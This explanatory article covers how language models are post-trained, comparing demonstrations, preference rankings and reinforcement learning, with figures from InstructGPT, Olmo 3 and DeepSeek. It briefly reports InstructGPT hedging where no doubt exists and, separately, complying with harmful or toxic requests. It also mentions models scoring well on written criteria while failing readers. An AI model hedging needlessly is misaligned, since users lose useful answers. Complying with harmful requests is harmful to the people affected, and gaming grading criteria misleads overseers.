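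Kaplan and colleagues changed the training instead. They tuned the model on known facts for one pass, kept a frozen copy, and penalised the model for moving away from the copy's predictions as it learned new facts. This reduced the loss of old facts from 15 points to 2. A similar penalty had stopped Shi and colleagues' model from learning to answer requests, but that penalty kept the model close to the untuned base model, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' copy had already learned to answer. On 15,000 Alpaca pairs, factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary tuning and 1.7 with the penalty, and the model followed requests equally well with both methods.

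### Which aims come first

Demonstrations also reflect priorities that the model can't infer from them, such as OpenAI's rule that helpfulness came first. Suppose a customer asks for an advertisement that calls an ordinary soap a cure for eczema. An annotator who puts helpfulness first would write it, and so would one who doesn't notice that the claim is false. The model can learn from either response to write what such customers want, but it can't learn how the annotator weighed honesty against helpfulness.

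A judge who prefers an honest advertisement to the false one reveals more, because both responses answer the request and differ mainly in honesty. But this preference isn't part of the customer's intent. A model that recognised that intent perfectly would write the false claim, so it has to learn from someone else when not to do what the customer wants.

InstructGPT had little chance to learn to put truthfulness and avoiding harm first, since OpenAI asked annotators to prioritize them only when judging the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues report that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When they told it to be toxic, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

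### What comparisons add

Ouyang and colleagues found that, on the same customers' prompts, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the supervised model of the same size 73.4% of the time. Annotators who had produced no training data had similar preferences.

InstructGPT began as the supervised model, so the gain came from the later training on annotators' rankings. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs of responses. From these pairs, the scoring model learned to give each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r$, by reducing the loss

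$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The loss is 0.31 when the better response scores one point higher than the worse one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so two wordings that annotators like equally can have the same score, while a response with the wrong month can score lower. The ranked responses came from OpenAI's own models, so the rankings also covered mistakes those models made.

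The comparison doesn't show that a ranking is worth more than a demonstration, because OpenAI collected rankings for 33,000 prompts and demonstrations for only 13,000, and used far more computation on reinforcement learning than on supervised training. The supervised model also remained important during reinforcement learning, since a penalty kept the new model's predictions close to those of the supervised model.

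Training on rankings has limits too. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told annotators to reward humility. The model seems to have learned that hedging scores well, but not when there is reason for doubt.

In later models, preference training can affect how often the model invents facts. Becker and colleagues tested Olmo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, after each stage of its training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused 9 of 500 requests for biographies, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. After preference training, it refused 200 and 45.7% of its claims were supported. The number of supported claims also rose. On a broader set of topics, though, the share of supported claims hardly changed.

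### How much of the work supervised tuning does now

Current developers have mostly kept supervised tuning and added more reinforcement learning after it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls this order standard. Developers may also repeat the stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek trained its R1 model first on selected examples of long reasoning, then with reinforcement learning, then on the best responses the model had produced, and finally with more reinforcement learning.

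In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the computation for each stage of Olmo 3. The table shows the final training runs of two 32-billion-weight versions, in hours on one graphics chip. "Instruct" answers directly and "Think" reasons at length first. Both start from the same supervised tuning on reasoning.

| Stage | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning on reasoning (shared) | 18,070 | 18,070 |
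| Supervised tuning on instructions | 647 | none |
| Preference training | 775 | 661 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5,706 | 95,900 |

Supervised tuning accounts for about 16% of this computation for Olmo 3 Think. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the share is 74% if the shared stage is counted and 9% if it is not. Across all the Olmo 3 models, including experiments and failed runs, supervised tuning took about 17% and reinforcement learning took 79%.

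These figures measure computation, not how much each stage changes the model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning takes so much computation mainly because the model has to write its own responses, and Think's averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The imbalance isn't new, since InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much computation as its supervised tuning.

### Constraints and grading criteria

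Much reinforcement learning now rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Developers also train instruction following this way. According to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which repeated the training of OLMo 2, the rewards came from checking either mathematical answers or whether responses met constraints in the instructions. Morrison and colleagues report that this kind of training raised Olmo 3's scores on two instruction-following tests by 8 to 13 points over preference training.

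A program can check that a summary has fewer than 50 words, but not that it suits a seven-year-old. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using written grading criteria. The model being trained also grades the responses, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its writing. DeepSeek says this needs only a small number of human annotations.

Written criteria can state what a demonstration leaves implicit, such as "explains why the bridge is unsafe" or "leaves out the council's budget". They might teach a model more about what a requester wants than a single example summary does. But someone has to work out the criteria first, and a model can score well on them while failing the reader in a way nobody listed.

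DeepSeek-V4 also uses a form of imitation that gives the model guidance on text containing its own mistakes, which written responses do not provide. DeepSeek first trained specialist models, each with supervised tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then used on-policy distillation instead of a final round of mixed reinforcement learning. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher model's predictions at each token.

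### Where demonstrations still help

Reinforcement learning can only reward good responses that the model already produces sometimes. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If demonstrations raise its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 57%. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) used supervised tuning for this purpose on a model for planning and scheduling problems. The training data contained 1,410 checked solutions, including 405 to problems on which the base model had scored zero.

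*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its simplified model of training, reinforcement learning alone makes little progress at first, and supervised tuning removes this delay. Using both stages after pretraining gives better results than omitting either, at every limited budget the paper considers. The best share of the budget for reinforcement learning grows as the demonstrations become less reliable.

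Training on demonstrations also takes less computation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that reinforcement learning needs about 10 operations per weight for each token: 2 to write it, 2 to compare it with a reference model and 6 to learn from it. Supervised tuning needs only the last 6. With eight attempts per request, each as long as a written response, reinforcement learning takes about 13 times as much computation. This comparison leaves out the cost of paying someone to write the response, which could exceed the cost of the computation when the request is difficult.

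Some requests have no reliable reward. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that user feedback may be rare, inconsistent or costly, and that in safety-critical work the right answer may be impossible to establish. A person can often write a good letter of condolence without being able to say what makes it good, and a model can still learn from the letter.
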